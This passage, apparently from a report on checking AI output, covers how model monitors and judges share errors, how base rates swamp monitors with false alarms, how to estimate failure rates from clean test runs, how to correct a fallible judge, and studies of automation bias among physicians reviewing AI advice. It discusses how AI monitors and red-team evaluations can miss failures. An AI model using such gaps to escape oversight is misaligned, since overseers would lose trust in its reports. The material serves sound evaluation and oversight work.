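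*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests another difference in design. A decision model, as the paper uses the term, is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, whereas an ordinary language model can reason before it judges. The paper compares two decision models, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five graded essays, conversations and other texts against written criteria.

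Rao and Callison-Burch then took 84 of the mistakes that each decision model made with the most confidence and checked what the language models had said about the same cases.

| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeated its confident errors | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

More expensive models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many of the errors. The human graders had disagreed on many of these cases. The graders may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case every model would have made the same "error" by reading the criteria literally. Similarly, if a clinic's pharmacists followed an unwritten local custom, a second model that knew only the clinic's documents would repeat the assistant's mistake.

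### What a different vendor or a different source buys

Using a monitor from another company helps a little. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing probes on models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Kohli's three most correlated pairs of models all came from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

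Individual pairs differ much more than these averages, with joint misses in Gorbett and colleagues' study ranging from 0.5% to 29%. A hospital choosing a monitor would therefore learn more by measuring joint misses on its own cases than by checking who made each model. A monitor from a different vendor also avoids the bias of model judges towards related models. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that changing the network architecture may not make errors much more diverse.

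A monitor that uses a different source of information can help even when it is the same model as the assistant. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested the guideline-based judge described earlier on an AI agent that diagnosed three abdominal diseases from hospital records. The agent and the judge used the same base model. For each diagnosis, software retrieved the relevant clinical guideline, and the judge estimated how well each of the agent's steps followed it. A simple statistical model, fitted to 100 cases with known answers, then turned these ratings into a probability that the diagnosis was right.

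The measure was how often the system scored a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the judge received, with Qwen2.5-7B | Correct case scored higher |
|---|---|
| No guideline text | 63% |
| A short summary of the guideline | 76% |
| The detailed guideline | 86% |

The judge and the calibration method stayed the same, so the improvement came from the text. Using three guidelines for each case raised the figure to 91%. Further checks raised it to 95%, partly by comparing the agent's work with guidelines for competing diagnoses. Abdominal pain, for instance, fits both an inflamed gallbladder and an inflamed pancreas, so a step that matches both guidelines should count for less than one that matches only the guideline for the diagnosis the agent chose.

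Three clinicians reviewed 50 cases and rated the tool's usefulness at 4.67 out of 5. One comment was that the scores helped them know where to review. Their ratings do not show that the tool helped them catch more errors. The tests also used small models, and half of the diagnoses were wrong by design. Zhang and colleagues warn that guidelines can be flawed or out of date, and a monitor that relies on an outdated guideline could reject a correct diagnosis.

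### When the evidence is there and the monitor misses it

A monitor can overlook an error even when it has all the information needed to detect it. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) asked two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, to review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, after planting 145 errors in 55 of them. Each error contradicted something else in the same paper, such as a speed-up given as 2.5 times in the abstract and 2.25 times in the results.

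The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers, claims and figures. They had the same evidence both times, so some of the missed errors were due to the instructions. A hospital will probably catch more errors if it asks a monitor to compare the dose, the date of the blood test and the patient's weight with the record than if it asks for a general opinion of the dose.

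The models' overall scores were also a poor guide to quality. Human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to papers that clearly deserved rejection and 6.8 to those that clearly deserved acceptance, while the models' averages stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. When the models received the figures as well as the text, they gave higher scores but found a smaller share of the errors. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the model had never received.

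Alharbi tested only two models, neither of them among the strongest of 2026, and did not measure how many of the planted errors human reviewers would have found. The results for particular kinds of error still help show what a second monitor would add. In ordinary reviews of the text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the altered numbers and Qwen2.5-VL caught 1%, so adding Qwen to Pixtral would have helped very little. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls as a network gets deeper when the tables show it rising.

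## Measuring how reliable a check is

Alharbi planted errors in papers to measure each reviewing model's catch rate, the share of errors that it flagged. A hospital choosing a dose monitor also needs to know how many correct doses the monitor would flag by mistake and how many wrong doses there are to find.

### From rates to counts

A check's false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, and the base rate of error is the share of outputs that are wrong before any check. If *c* is the catch rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the share of flags that point to a real error is

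real share of flags = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose the clinic's assistant makes 10,000 dosing decisions, and 2% of them are wrong. A monitor has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The developer then improves the assistant until 0.2% of its decisions are wrong, while the monitor stays the same.

| | 2% of decisions wrong | 0.2% of decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 20 |
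| Wrong decisions flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 490 | 499 |
| All flags | 670 | 517 |
| Share of flags that are real | 27% | 3.5% |
| Errors that pass | 20 among 9,330 | 2 among 9,483 |

When 2% of decisions are wrong, the monitor's verdict is right in 94.9% of cases, yet almost three in four of its flags are false alarms. This is because it wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 correct decisions, or 490, and correctly flags 180 errors.

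The better assistant makes 90% fewer errors, but the number of flags falls by only 23%. A pharmacist who used to find a real error in about one in four flags now finds one in 29. To bring the share of flags that are real errors back to 27%, the monitor's false-alarm rate would also have to fall tenfold, to about 0.5%. The clinic could raise the monitor's threshold for flagging, but the monitor would then catch fewer errors.

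*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a real case with a similar base rate. Its detector flags false statements that peer reviewers make about the papers they review. Annotators found 20 such statements in 1,161 real reviews, and the detector caught all of them, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If each statement was in a different review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its flags were correct.

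### What rare errors do to reviewers

The pharmacist with 517 flags could dismiss all of them and be right 96.5% of the time. Psychologists have studied the effect of such odds by having people search images for a target that is usually absent, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

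*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other items about as well as when they were more common, but they required more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. In most studies, rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, a range that includes the pharmacist's 3.5%.

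The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn that nothing was there, as does a pharmacist who opens one false alarm after another. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished. Searching an image is also a different task from reading a dosing decision.

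Another explanation is that attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

Planting extra targets can help people find rare ones. Airport systems already project fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags, and tell screeners immediately after they detect one that the threat was not real. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 trials with a known target into 250 ordinary trials, only 10% of which had a target. People then found more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the planted trials. A clinic that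 plants only kidney-related dosing errors may therefore do little to help its pharmacists notice allergy-related errors.

### How many clean cases a safety claim needs

Suppose experts examine *n* decisions and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. So 300 clean cases are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 needs 30,000 clean cases, or about 47,000 cases if one failure turns up.

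Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" when a trial finds no case of a suspected side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests designed to provoke harmful replies from a model. If none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public test set, produced a harmful reply, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies would be 0.57%. If none of 2,100 prompts did, the upper bound would be 0.14%.

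A clean result is even weaker evidence that a model has improved. Kaur compares a model that gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful replies is 77% as likely for the worse model as for the better one, so it barely distinguishes them.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a model given extra training on secure code. Two thousand runs typically contained no failure, so the researchers could not tell whether the training had made failures rarer. Their method reverses the training's effect on the model's token probabilities until failures are common enough to count. It then uses those failures to estimate the failure rate of the model as trained.

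The rule of three assumes that whoever examines the cases will recognise every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before accepting a report of zero events. If the examiners notice only half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*, and supporting a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 60,000 cases with no failures found.

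*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme example from a company's food-ordering agent. An automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, which by the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3%. When people read the same conversations in full, they confirmed 23 distinct defects.

A perfect catch rate needs the same caution. The detector in *HalluPeer* caught all 20 errors, but with so few tested, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

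### Correcting for a fallible judge

Few organisations can pay experts to read 30,000 decisions, so many have a model judge them instead. The share of outputs that the judge flags is a poor estimate of the error rate. In the dosing example, the monitor flags 6.7% of decisions when only 2% are wrong. The flagged share is a mixture of caught errors and false alarms:

flagged share = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

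Solving for *b* gives the correction:

true error rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the monitor, this is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which recovers the 2%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for model judges.

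The two rates have to come from a calibration set, meaning cases that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those rates. In one of its examples, about 200 labelled cases narrow the interval to ten percentage points.

An interval that wide is no use for estimating an error rate of 2%. If the monitor's false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the corrected error rate would be 3.1%, and if it were 6%, the corrected rate would be 0.8%. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point requires expert labels for about 1,800 correct decisions.

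With that many labels, the clinic might do better without the judge. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to calibrate a judge with using the same number to estimate the error rate directly from a random sample. Calibration works best when the judge is accurate and about half of the outputs are wrong. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark. By their formula, the corrected estimate for the dosing figures has more than three times the variance of an estimate from expert labels alone.

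The correction stays valid when the base rate changes, provided the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption and lists it as a limitation. In the study, GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of the same paper were similar. On a calibration set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs.

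Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which the condition fails. Two judges, one of them Mistral Large, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to mathematics and biology questions. In biology, the difference between Mistral Large's catch rate and its false-alarm rate was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies any error in the rates. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same rates, a comparison in biology favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

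Fiedler also tested a method that starts from human labels and uses the judge only to reduce the noise. It handled weak judges better but needs new human labels for every model. By the same logic, a clinic that replaces its assistant should measure its monitor again, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

### Where the right answers come from

All these calculations require knowing which outputs are wrong. Experts usually supply those labels, but they disagree with each other. In six of the collections of graded texts that Rao and Callison-Burch used, a single human rater matched the rounded average of the others only 51% to 73% of the time. A perfect monitor would appear to make many mistakes if it were scored against one such rater's labels.

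An answer key can also be incomplete. In the Canadian legal benchmark, Zhao and colleagues found that the automatic scoring had counted as wrong many documents that experts judged relevant.

A check can be judged against later outcomes, which don't depend on anyone's opinion but are hard to interpret. A patient on twice the right dose may have no symptoms, while another may react badly to the correct dose. And if a pharmacist corrects a flagged dose, nobody learns what effect the original dose would have had.

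A tester who plants errors knows in advance what the check should find. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives practical reasons for planting them: natural errors are rare, unpredictable and expensive to label. If 0.2% of decisions are wrong, experts must read about 50,000 decisions to collect 100 natural errors. For *OptArgus* (2026), a system that finds errors in mathematical models written by AI, the researchers collected natural errors from 13 language models, leaving out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because these two would have made too few.

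In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors of four types and three degrees of severity in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They also gave the reviewing systems an untouched copy of each paper to count false objections. Because real papers already contain mistakes, the researchers had to judge each objection to an untouched copy separately, using model panels and computer checks.

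Catch rates ranged from under 3% for two small specialised models to 81% for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions on the machine-learning papers. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, and mathematical objections were the main source. On the astrophysics papers, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited works caught 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%.

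For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The best system made 512 comments in total, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many of its comments on anything other than the planted errors were right.

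Planted errors can be much easier to find than real ones. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests whether models can locate errors in long image captions. It uses the F1 score, which is high only if a model marks most of the wrong words and few correct ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. The researchers conclude that planted errors can still show which models are better. A clinic may therefore find them more useful for choosing between monitors than for predicting how many errors the chosen one will catch. The gap does not always appear, though. The detector in *HalluPeer* learned only from planted errors and still caught all 20 real ones.

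### The misses nobody looks for

A clinic that investigates only flagged decisions cannot measure its monitor's catch rate. In the example with 2% of decisions wrong, the pharmacists review 670 flagged decisions and find 180 errors. They would get the same result if 360 decisions were wrong and the monitor caught half of them.

Experts have to check a random sample of unflagged decisions to tell the two situations apart. In a sample of 500 from the 9,330 that passed, they should find about one error if the catch rate is 90% and nearly ten if it is 50%. If they find none, by the rule of three there could still be up to 56 missed errors among the 9,330, and the catch rate could be as low as 76%.

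Misses also stay hidden because people take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) calls this "AI Omission Trust". In its example, an AI system overlooks a nodule in a chest X-ray, the radiologist looks less carefully because there was no alert, and the hospital records the miss as the radiologist's. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens.

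Ordinary review of unflagged cases can catch some of these errors as well as measure them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only its flags brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, while adding ordinary review brought 25. When it flagged all of them, the figures were 21 and 27. Ordinary review still helped because there were some kinds of error the AI could not detect. These results depend on the rates the researchers assumed.

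### From benchmark to live use

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detector's score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector. In one of their illustrations, the same marked passage scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the answer key marks errors by character, word, name or sentence. A published score can therefore be a poor guide to how well a monitor will perform in a clinic, even if the monitor is unchanged.

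A monitor's catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found that most systems caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. If a developer's improvements remove the assistant's obvious mistakes first, the monitor will catch a smaller share of those that remain. The figures for the improved assistant assume that the catch rate stays at 90%, so they are probably too optimistic.

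A check may also be less thorough in use than in testing. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial drafts that sometimes contained one wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. A company that tests with nine lookups and then pays for one will miss most of the errors it expected to catch.

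The monitor can change without notice. Litvak points out that several providers update models without changing their names, and that the two commercial review tools gave no version number. A clinic can detect these changes by running the same planted cases through its monitor at regular intervals. It also needs fresh expert labels on a random sample of current decisions, because the old planted cases won't show whether the patients or the assistant's errors have changed.

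Some failures lie in the connections between components. In the food-ordering system, a judge model had noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use those notes and blocked a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or failed a fixed test. Planting a defect and following it through the whole system would have exposed this problem, while testing the judge alone would not.

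## How well human reviewers catch a model's errors

Many of the checks described so far leave the final decision to a person. For example, a monitor flags a dose, and a pharmacist decides whether the patient gets it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that these checks rely on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

### What a reviewer needs

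A reviewer can reliably catch a model's errors only if she has information the model lacked, the skill to judge how it affects the decision, time to check the output before anyone acts on it, and the power to overrule it. When a model recommends a drug dose, for example, a night nurse may see that the patient is clearly dehydrated but have no authority to change the order. A senior doctor with that authority may sign fifty orders in a row without seeing any of the patients.

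Reviewers' own skill can also fade. *Augmentation or erosion?* (José Daniel Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of doctors who used AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After AI use became routine, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study only compared results before and after, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall.

A reviewer who meets all four conditions must still tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance. Reviewers over-rely if they accept incorrect advice and under-rely if they reject correct advice. Counting how often a reviewer agrees with the AI doesn't measure appropriate reliance. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves every output unread will also be right 95% of the time but won't catch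 any of the AI's errors.

### Automation bias and reasonable deference

Suppose a model suggests a dose based on a creatinine of 1.06, and a pharmacist approves it without looking at the laboratory report on her screen, which gives 1.6. That is automation bias, because she accepted the suggestion when she could easily have seen the evidence against it. If the only result she can see is 1.06, approving the dose is a reasonable response to wrong information. The patient gets the same overdose either way, but a reminder to check might help in the first case, while in the second the pharmacist needs the correct result.

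Deferring to an AI can even be the best policy. Take an AI that classifies heart sounds as normal or abnormal and is right with probability *a*, and a doctor who is right with probability *h* when working alone. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Assuming that their errors are independent, the chance that it is the AI is

*a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

If an AI is right 96% of the time and a doctor is right 80% of the time, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is 86%. A doctor who knows only these figures should usually accept the AI's answer. But if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60%, the chance is only 27%, and she should keep her own answer. Her best response to a disagreement therefore depends on whether she knows that the AI has become less accurate.

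### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Radiologists had trouble with wrong advice before language models existed. Sánchez's review includes an older mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a previously good system starts to fail, which is a harder task.

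The 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI advising them was 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its advice by hand so that it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed a picture of the sound wave from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

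Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they classified each sound. The other half classified each sound first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Psychologists call the second method cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before the AI's advice can influence them.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. Harder sounds cannot explain the decline, because the judge-first group's accuracy before seeing the advice did not fall significantly over the experiment. From the second block on, participants did better than the AI, so they rejected some of its wrong advice. But they did worse than the judge-first group had done unaided on the same sounds, so on balance they gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

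Judging first did not help overall. On the last ten sounds, people who judged first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Scores varied so widely that this gap, from one block and two groups of 24, could be chance. The result does not support the idea that judging first protects people from bad advice.

Few participants noticed the malfunction. Afterwards, six of the 48 reported that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18.

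The participants never learned the right answers, so apart from the mismatched pictures, their only clue to the AI's accuracy was how often they disagreed with it. Under the same assumptions as before, a doctor who is right 80% of the time should disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about two sounds in ten. That should rise to four in ten when the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, five when it falls to 50%, and eight when the AI is always wrong. A doctor who kept a tally would see the change. But to a doctor who takes one case at a time, each disagreement looks like the ones that occur when the AI is accurate, in which the AI is probably right.

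The confidence ratings fit this account. As the experiment went on, members of the judge-first group became less sure of the answers they gave before seeing the advice, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence also dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants came to doubt themselves instead of the system. They propose that hospitals and developers share the job of watching for malfunctions, since these organisations can track shifts across many patients.

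The experiment has several limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced doctors. Experience made no difference to the results, but 11 people are too few to be sure of that. The AI was not a language model, and it gave a verdict without reasons. Participants could not examine the patient, as a doctor with a stethoscope normally can. The AI also got worse quickly and always in the same order. On the last ten sounds, both the advice and the pictures were wrong, so nobody can tell which misled participants more.

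### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

A language model can give reasons for its wrong answers, which might make them harder to reject. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

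Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases. If the whole drop in the reasoning score came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 23 points on those cases.

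The trial may show the effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. No group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so the trial cannot establish whether the physicians followed the advice because it came from a machine. No group worked without ChatGPT either, so the gap combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice would have given.

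The objection does not rule out automation bias, however. Physicians could ignore the recommendations, consult ordinary references and spend an average of 12 minutes on each case. Some probably accepted an error that a little checking would have exposed, which is automation bias as defined here. We cannot tell from the trial how many did. A hospital should expect accuracy to fall under either explanation, but it needs to know the cause before it can choose a remedy.

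### Evidence that contradicts the AI

One way to separate the two explanations is to give people evidence that the AI is wrong and see whether they use it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) did this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

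| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51 | 47.2 |
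| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients because of a false label. In the second, they judged a worthless drug to be moderately effective, although they had enough evidence to see that it didn't work. On average, they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those 19 recovered anyway.

The physicians' choices made the evidence harder to interpret. People who act on a label tend to collect cases that seem to confirm it. In the first experiment, the physicians treated all but about three of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive", which left almost no untreated patients for comparison.

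These results show that physicians can fail to use contradicting evidence, but they don't show that the AI was the reason, because no group received the same labels from another source. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern without explicitly attributing the labels to an AI. The physicians' general attitudes to AI also did not predict how much they followed the labels. The objection to the ChatGPT trial therefore applies here too, since people may learn poorly from outcomes once they have been given a label, whatever its source.

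The task was also artificial. Vinas and colleagues gave the physicians no medical history and no other treatment to choose, and did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to, so a physician might reasonably have assumed that the AI's classification had passed some test.

### When the AI explains itself

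An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked without GPT-4, and the other three each received its diagnoses in a different format, with the errors left in.

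| Form of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

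The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was right. The ranked list had the worst results. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth.

They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses, no fewer than those who saw almost no explanation. Part of the advantage over the list came from the advice itself, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. It was no longer significant when the comparison was limited to cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this left out the cases where the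 advice had made the most difference.

A reader's expertise also affects what an explanation does. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. When an AI gave them only its verdict, their accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points if the AI was right and fell by 14.6 if it was wrong. When a language model also explained the verdict, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 21.1. By these figures, adding explanations improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, but people are still misled more often when it is wrong.

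In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Wrong advice from the AI barely changed their accuracy, but they had little accuracy to lose, because their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases without the AI. This result is therefore weak evidence for the study's claim that expertise made them resilient. A comparison with 320 medical students supports the claim better, because the students deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did on the same task.

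### Which remedies have worked

The most popular remedy is to have people judge before they see the AI's suggestion, and the dermatology study tested this too. The order made no difference to final accuracy among either the public or the physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead researcher's department at Columbia University (DBMI), says that the order mattered almost as much as who was judging. That claim is based on a different measure, the share of participants who were "deferential", meaning right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who received language-model explanations, this share was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion first.

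The measure is weak for this group because each physician saw only two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of missing all of those cases and being counted as deferential. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped more when doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses. Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice may protect doctors against wrong advice but also reduce the benefit of right advice.

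Marking the doubtful cases has better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated their earlier design with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again planting errors in three of six recommendations. Half of the physicians also received a nudge, a cue that steers attention without restricting choice. The nudge included ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green accuracy rating for each recommendation. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

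The physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. The trial tested both parts together, so their separate effects are unknown. The traffic light also gave physicians the verdict of three monitors, so it did more than direct their attention. It should help least with errors that language models share, because a wrong diagnosis would then get a green light.

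Making reviewers responsible for the outcome did not help by itself. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 physicians read different statements of who would be responsible for errors before diagnosing ten cases, first alone and then with advice from GPT-5.2.

| Who was responsible | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
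| No statement (control group) | 59.2% |
| The physician, fully | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers, equally | 49.6% |
| "Dynamic": reminders of responsibility where physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

The drop under equal responsibility was not statistically significant, but the gain in the dynamic group was. These results give a hospital no reason to expect that merely declaring its doctors accountable for AI errors will help them catch more. A reminder at the moment of disagreement shows them where to look again. But it couldn't help when the physician and GPT-5.2 made the same mistake, because the software moved straight to the next case whenever they agreed. The 12.5-point gain is also imprecise because each group had only 24 physicians.

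Warnings about AI errors have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on a classification task. Telling participants exact error rates helped them resist wrong suggestions in the first experiment, and a general warning did so in the second. In the third, a general warning did not stop participants from following wrong suggestions while they used the AI, but it made them less likely to repeat its mistakes later when they worked alone.

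A more specific warning would tell people how reliable the AI is on cases like the one in front of them. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes an AI that is 80% accurate overall and also reports its accuracy for similar individuals. This could supply the up-to-date, case-specific value of *a* that the doctor in the heart-sound example lacked. But showing a track record can backfire. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users who saw a display of the AI's past performance still tended to follow it when it was wrong, and the display probably increased their reliance. Questions that prompted users to reflect on the AI's suggestion worked better, leading them to follow right suggestions more often and wrong ones less often.

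### Matching faces

All the experiments with professionals come from medicine, and lawyers, recruiters and benefits officers work under different conditions. Face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, is a useful comparison because it requires no medical knowledge and resembles an ordinary identity check. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, participants performed much worse in every experiment when the AI's prediction was wrong. Their mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than a border officer would be.

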